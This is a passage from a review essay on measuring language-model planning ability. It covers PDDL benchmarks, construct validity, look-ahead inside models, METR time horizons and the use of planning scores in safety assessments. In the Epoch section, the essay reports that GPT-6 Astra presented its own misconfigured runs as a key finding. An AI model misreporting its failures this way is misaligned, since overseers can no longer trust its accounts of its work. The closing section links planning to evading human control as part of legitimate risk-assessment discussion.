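Working step by step, the model solved three more problems but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. With one run per problem, a difference of three could easily be chance. The model also stopped work on six problems, classing them as unsolvable, although whole-plan retries solved four of them.

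Göbel and colleagues suggest that the feedback helped so little because it confirmed that an action was legal but didn't show whether it brought the goal closer. A failed test in programming, by contrast, points to a fault. They propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal. That might well raise the score, but a planner's heuristic would then be guiding the search, so the model would deserve less of the credit.

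They also found that Haiku's plans were often shorter than those from a version of LAMA that keeps improving its plans until time runs out. They suggest that the model was recalling solutions. That is possible, but short plans aren't good evidence of recall, because simple Blocksworld procedures that leave correctly placed blocks alone also produce fairly short plans, without search or memory of a particular problem.

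### When valid PDDL describes the wrong problem

A planner's plan is guaranteed to be correct only for the problem the planner is given. In the four-block problem, red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to put orange on red. The table shows three mistakes a model could make when translating this problem for the planner.

| Mistake | What the planner returns | What happens in the original problem |
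|---|---|---|
| The goal says red on orange | Unstack yellow, put it down, unstack red, stack red on orange | The plan runs but builds the wrong tower |
| The initial state says yellow is on the table and orange is clear | Pick up orange, stack it on red | The first action fails because yellow is on orange |
| The initial state doesn't say that red is clear | No plan | The problem looks impossible |

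Only the last mistake makes the planner fail. The files with the other two mistakes are valid PDDL, and VAL accepts the resulting plans because it checks them against the same faulty files.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares each model's translation of a problem description into PDDL with a correct one. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems from Blocksworld, Gripper and Floortile. The domain file is given, so the model writes only the objects, initial state and goal. A program turns both versions into graphs, adds any goal facts that must hold but go unstated, and checks whether the objects can be matched so that the graphs are identical. It therefore accepts different ways of writing the same problem. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Accuracy rose considerably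 when Zuo and colleagues ignored object types that the models had added unasked, so some of the errors were formalities.

Newer models do far better on these domains. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair allowed. GPT-5.5 described the right problem in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in all cases.

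Problems with durations or quantities are harder to assess. Between 93% and 100% of the two models' files passed all the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. For these problems, a match requires the same facts and the same cost measure, so a file that doesn't match may still be correct. A language model also judged whether each file was faithful to the description. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of these judgements by hand, they agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance.

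Running the plan in the original problem avoids both difficulties. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulator that the model can't use while it works. The test set has 106 problems from four domains, described in ordinary language without the actions' preconditions or effects, so the model has to write the domain file as well. The PDDLCoder system lets a model edit its files, call a planner and use a second model call to criticise the plan. The table compares the system with two older translation systems and with direct generation, all using the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

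| Method | No valid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL, adapted | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Direct generation, reasoning step by step | – | – | 27 | 79 |

A planner helped only when the model could describe the problem well. The two older systems did worse than the same model planning by itself, largely because many of their files were invalid. Without the critic, PDDLCoder's success rate in a domain about moving rings between pegs fell from 93% to 40%. The model often left out the rule that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it, and the planner could not detect the omission.

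Direct generation did slightly better than PDDLCoder on the rings (97%) but much worse on Satellite (56% versus 94%), and it failed on every problem with more than 100 objects. The planner therefore probably helped most on large problems.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NL-PDDL-Bench, a set of about 460,000 pairs of descriptions and PDDL files from 13 domains. The benchmark measures whether a model's PDDL file is readable, whether a planner can solve it, how many facts it shares with the reference file, and whether the two files lead to similar plans. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote readable files 76% of the time, but a planner could solve only 10% of those. Training raised the share of readable files that a planner could solve to 80%, and repair guided by the planner's error messages added less than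 one percentage point.

The trained model scored 78% on Logistics and 87% on Mystery Blocksworld with Fast Downward, while Claude 4.6, planning directly, scored 56% and 61%. Jiang and colleagues warn that these scores aren't directly comparable, because their small model never had to search. The two models may also have been scored differently. Jiang and colleagues' standard success rate counts the readable files for which a planner finds a plan. If they used it here, the 78% leaves out unreadable files and may include plans for the wrong problem.

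### Programs that solve a whole domain

When a model writes a program to solve a planning problem, how much of the planning the model did depends on the kind of program. A general search program needs only the rules of the domain, and the computer then searches for the plan. A program that puts every block on the table and then builds the towers does no search, but the model had to know or discover that this method always works. The short programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi also follow a fixed procedure.

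Testers can run such a program on hundreds of new instances with little effort, so they can easily tell a general method from a lucky plan. A high score is good evidence that the method is general, but it is little evidence of whether the model could carry out the method itself or would have found one for an unfamiliar domain.

### Is the model or the whole system being tested?

Schepanowski and Ling left out code tools because a search algorithm can solve the 8-puzzle without the model forming any strategy. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly argue that translation reveals nothing about the model's own planning ability. If this argument is right, the suitable tests are direct generation and step-by-step tests in which the simulator gives no hints about progress.

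People who use these systems have no reason to forbid a planner. Zuo and colleagues say translation is arguably a more natural use of a language model than planning. Kambhampati and colleagues favor combined systems because, they argue, separate critics can check requirements that no single planner's language can express. They concede that using a planner directly may be orders of magnitude more efficient when it can handle the problem.

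Someone choosing software needs the whole system's score and its cost, but judging whether language models can plan requires the unaided score or a measure of what the model added. Valmeekam and colleagues measured GPT-4's contribution in a 2023 study by giving its plans, right or wrong, to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs it, and counting the search steps LPG needed. Every final plan was valid, but this isn't evidence of GPT-4's ability because LPG returns only valid plans. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 steps from GPT-4's drafts, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. In Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 from GPT-4's drafts and 15.8 from an empty plan, so the drafts didn't help there.

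## From a benchmark score to general planning ability

Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of new planning problems without tools, feedback or retries. The credit then belongs to the model, not to an external planner or validator. People who quote such a score usually want to conclude that the model can plan, which is a broader claim than that it solved those problems. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if a score and a capability were the same thing.

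How well a benchmark score supports a conclusion about general planning ability depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

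One kind of evidence that a benchmark measures general planning ability is that its results agree with those of other planning tests. For planning suites, this evidence is mixed. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-5.4 on PlanBench problems but far worse on meeting planning. Unless something unrelated to planning lowered one of these scores, the two tests can't both be good measures of a single general ability.

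The argument from a score to a general ability has four steps:

1. The test items are planning problems.
2. The model solves them by planning.
3. The items represent planning in general.
4. The model can therefore plan in new settings.

### What counts as a planning problem

The formal definition of planning includes problems that hardly require planning. Sudoku is one, and Blocksworld is another for anyone who knows to start by putting every block on the table. A critic can therefore accept a high score and still deny that the model did anything worth calling planning.

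Easy planning problems still count as planning, just as 2 + 2 is still arithmetic, but success on them supports a weaker conclusion, because the model may have solved only problems that need no search. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define exactly what they measure and what they exclude, for instance by stating that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning.

A tester interested in search would choose domains that can't be solved by a simple procedure, such as Sokoban. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where a simple procedure is enough. Its overall lead over Scorpion Maidu is therefore weak evidence of how well it searches.

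### Recall, recipes and new problems

A model can also produce a correct plan from memory. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it still recognised and seven fewer in the four it didn't. If its success depended on recognising a domain, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

This is good evidence against recall of particular domains, but it doesn't show how the model found its plans. Corrêa and colleagues report that in Blocksworld the model often unstacked everything and rebuilt from the table, a method it may well have learned from its training data. Applying this method to hundreds of blocks still requires carefully tracking the state, but not comparing alternative plans. Whether to call that planning is partly a matter of definition. In practice, a model that relies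 on learned methods of this kind will do well in domains that have one and badly elsewhere, while a model with a general search method should cope with both.

### Looking ahead inside a model

Experiments on the internal workings of language models have shown that they can look ahead, at least over short distances, even though they write one token at a time.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line normally ended with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this experiment to motivate a definition under which a model plans if it represents a future token at an earlier position and that representation causally influences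 all the tokens leading up to the future token.

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides implicit planning into forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, and backward planning, in which that later word shapes the words before it. For example, a model that has already settled on "elephant" should write "an" and not "a". The study reports evidence of implicit planning, which requires both, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

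Other studies have found less evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 models plan forward but not backward when completing couplets. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, artificially activating the features for a new rhyme changed both the last word of the line and the words before it. But an unaltered model given those earlier words still finished the line with the original rhyme up to about 60% of the time, so those words had not led up to the new rhyme.

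*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict later words from a model's internal activity. In couplets, the activity at the end of the first line was especially informative about the upcoming rhyme, but in general text, the probes just became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. Of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model in each showed a clear effect at the line break.

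The rhyme experiments show that language models sometimes look ahead. They are weak evidence about the kind of planning that benchmarks test, because choosing a rhyme in advance doesn't involve tracking a changing state, meeting preconditions or avoiding dead ends. A reasoning model that doesn't look ahead internally might still be able to plan, since it can try out moves in its written working and reject the bad ones. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) described it as still unclear whether reasoning models look ahead internally as ordinary language models do.

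How much the mechanism matters is also debatable if a model keeps solving new problems. Someone who needs a plan for tomorrow's deliveries can check it and use it, however the model found it. But no test covers every problem the model will be given, and knowing the mechanism helps to predict performance on the rest. For example, a model that always unstacks every block should produce valid plans in large Blocksworld problems, but often not the shortest ones. It should also fail if the table has room for only three stacks. Testers can check such predictions without examining the model's internals. If two theories of how a model works predict the same results on every problem anyone can devise, the choice between them doesn't affect what the score can be used for.

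### What most suites leave out

A test can measure one part of an ability well and miss the rest. Most planning suites state all the facts and rules, give every action a single outcome and fix the goal from the start. The table shows how small changes to the four-block problem would require abilities that these suites don't test.

| What most suites leave out | A version of the four-block problem | What the model would also have to do |
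|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The yellow block hides what is under it | Look before choosing, or find a plan that works in every case |
| Durations | Glue on the red block sets in two minutes | Schedule actions against a deadline |
| Changing goals | Halfway through, the user asks for blue on top | Keep the useful part of the plan and revise the rest |
| Competing goals | There is time to build only one of two towers | Decide which goal to give up |
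| An unknown action model | The prompt doesn't say that the hand holds one block at a time | Discover the rules by experiment |

Some benchmarks cover parts of this list. Those set in simulated homes require agents to search for objects, and PlanBench's replanning test changes the state partway through but keeps the goal the same.

An agent that lacks some facts about its environment has to choose whether to plan around guesses. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes conservative reasoning, which commits only to facts the agent has observed, from aggressive reasoning, which assumes the missing facts and plans all the way to the goal. An agent looking for a potato could open the fridge and then decide what to do, or write a full plan on the assumption that the potato is there. The aggressive plan saves time if the guess is right. A prompt that lists every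 fact can't show which approach a model takes, or whether it avoids guesses that are too risky.

Models have recently become much better at discovering the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does. OpenAI's announcement of its latest model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The result is strong evidence that a language model can learn an action model in small, artificial worlds. It is less useful for measuring progress, because Astra's set-up preserved its reasoning between steps, and MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, notes that the older models on OpenAI's chart were at a disadvantage in this respect. The ARC Prize team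 also cautioned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

Defenders of classical benchmarks can argue that a good classical planner is useful well beyond classical problems. Katz and colleagues point out that programs can translate several harder variants into classical planning, including problems with an uncertain initial state and problems with preferences instead of strict goals. But someone still has to translate the problem, which can make it much larger, and a model that solves the translated version hasn't shown that it could have handled the original.

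Even within classical planning, eight domains are too few to estimate a model's average score precisely. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 68% in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the 360 tasks count as independent. But the tasks come from only eight domains, and the model's success rate ranged from 33% in Sokoban to 100% in Spanner. Treating each domain as a single observation widens the margin to about 21 points, which gives a range of 47% to 89% for the average over similar domains. That range also assumes that the eight domains are a random sample, which they aren't. The model's score in any single new domain could fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

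### Three positions on whether models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues are the best-known sceptics. In their 2024 study of o1 (Valmeekam et al.), they describe ordinary language models as approximate retrievers, which produce something close to what they have seen, and argue that approximate retrieval alone can't solve planning in a general and robust way. They accept that o1 is different and call it an approximate reasoner. Their main remaining objections are its cost and lack of guarantees. They argue that a system that confidently returns wrong plans shouldn't be used where safety depends on it or where mistakes can't be undone. They suggest pairing a cheaper model with a sound verifier.

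Corrêa and colleagues think it is becoming clear that LLMs can plan, and would rather ask what people should build with them. They take strong results across varied domains as a sign of real reasoning and not just memorisation. They limit the claim to satisficing planning. When a plan must have the lowest cost, they say, classical planners still have a decisive advantage.

Katz and colleagues argue that any verdict on the models needs the methods that planning researchers developed over decades: a stated type of problem, a sound validator, suitable baselines, new problems and full reporting of the resources used. They give no verdict themselves, but they see immense promise in language models for open-ended settings and for tasks where describing the problem is itself the challenge. They also answer three opposing views.

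| Opposing view | What Katz and colleagues concede | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with language models is a different problem. Goals shift and rules go unstated, so strict checks penalise useful systems. | Some tasks have no clear states, actions or goals. | Researchers should define a version with checkable answers. Until they do, the task falls outside standard planning. |
| Usefulness matters more than guarantees. | Retrying with a validator works if the model often produces valid plans. | Valid plans can be extremely rare in long problems. |
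| Contamination is inevitable, so tests should be harder and more realistic. | Fixed public test sets can be weak evidence. | Harder tests still need reliable checks and shouldn't mix many skills in one score. |

The least convincing reply is that planning without written rules is a different problem. This keeps the research well defined, but excludes much of what people ask language models to plan. Experts can judge whether a research plan or a holiday plan would work, even if nobody has written down the rules. Their judgements are slower and less consistent than a validator's, but they measure something people care about.

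The three positions conflict less than they seem to. The study by Corrêa and colleagues meets most of the demands made by Katz and colleagues, since it used new tasks, a sound validator and strong planners. It is therefore good evidence for satisficing planning in eight domains. It won't satisfy someone who wants guarantees, because test results can't provide them. The remaining disagreement is about what it means to say that a model can plan. The strongest models can plan in many classical domains if that means usually producing valid plans for unfamiliar problems, but neither they nor people can plan if it means never returning an invalid plan.

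### Planning scores and long real tasks

If a planning score reflects a general ability, it should help predict how well a model handles long pieces of real work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

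These results show that models can sustain much longer work than before, but they don't measure planning directly. A model writing software can run its code, read the errors and try again, so a longer horizon may come from better recovery, better knowledge of programming or better planning.

A 50% horizon is also a weak measure of reliability. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a nine-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

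The scale itself is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

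Models look less capable on real work than on checkable tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

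A planning benchmark probably wouldn't detect this mistake, because every action ran and no stated precondition failed. The plan was bad because carrying it out couldn't answer the question behind the experiment, and the model didn't notice this problem when the results came in.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, although two of them led Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Those two were roughly level on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. So even a broad average of benchmarks didn't predict which model would do better at this work. Epoch had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which is a reason for caution about these results. If testers remove the tasks that models master, the remaining tasks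 will always make models look further from replacing people than they are.

METR found a similar gap between checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The newest models came close, and METR rated their work "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

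Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the benchmark horizons come from converting one index into METR's scale, and the companies' tasks and estimates of human time may differ from METR's. But the 28% to 47% adjustments in the reanalysis of METR's data are too small to explain a factor of 33.

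Planning benchmarks probably have the same bias, because their main advantage is that a program can check the answers. Automatic checking also makes planning problems convenient for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for correct answers. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. A model could therefore improve quickly at solving PDDL problems and much more slowly at making plans that only experience or expert judgement can test.

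No one seems to have published a correlation between scores on planning suites and success on long real tasks. The closest evidence shows only that training on planning problems can improve scores on other benchmarks. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on PlanningBench, the gains extended to ChinaTravel, another travel benchmark, and to Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations.

A useful correlation would be hard to obtain. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests tend to rise together across generations, whether or not they depend on the same ability. Researchers would need to compare models of similar general ability and check whether the better planners also do better at long tasks. They would also need problems hard enough to separate the models, since scores of 98% and 99% on Blocksworld are too close to show which model plans better. With only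 ten models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

### Planning scores in safety assessments

People who assess AI risks care about planning because a model would need it to carry out a long cyberattack or evade human control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists the organisation's aims, which include finding better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control and better understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities.

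A misleading score can do harm in either direction, depending on what the assessors want to know.

| Source of error | Effect on the score | When assessing whether the model could be dangerous | When assessing whether people can rely on its plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prompting or too little reasoning | Too low | Assessors underestimate the danger | Assessors reject a system that would have been useful |
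| Recall of test problems | Too high | Assessors overestimate the danger and may restrict the model needlessly | Assessors trust a system that will fail on new problems |

Changing the prompt alone can change a score several times over. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, Llama 3 70B solved 12.6% of the plain Blocksworld problems with a worked example in the prompt and 34.2% without one. Removing the example lowered Gemini 1 Pro's score from 11.3% to 0.5%. Using the same prompt for both models would have badly underestimated one of them. Reasoning settings can matter even more, as they did for GPT-5.2 on DeepPlanning's travel tasks.

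Assessors looking for danger should therefore try several prompts and settings for each model and report the best result. The best of many noisy scores will be somewhat too high, so they should choose the prompt and settings using one set of problems and measure the score on another.

Results on a fixed test set can reasonably be read as an upper or a lower bound on performance, depending on the question. Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as an upper bound, because new problems may be harder for the model. For an assessor worried about misuse, they are closer to a lower bound, because someone with more time, better prompts or a classical planner may get more out of the model.

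A test that has become too easy also gives imprecise estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. An assessor who had set a safety limit of 40 hours couldn't have told from this estimate whether the model had crossed it.

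Planning results would be more useful for such decisions if they included both the model's best score on problems with ordinary names and its score on new problems with random names. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's two scores were so close that the choice hardly matters, but GPT-5's second score was about a quarter lower than its first. The higher score is the better starting point for assessing what GPT-5 could do if misused, since real targets have ordinary names. But anyone deciding whether to rely on its plans in an unfamiliar domain should start from the lower score, even though the strange names may make it a little too low.
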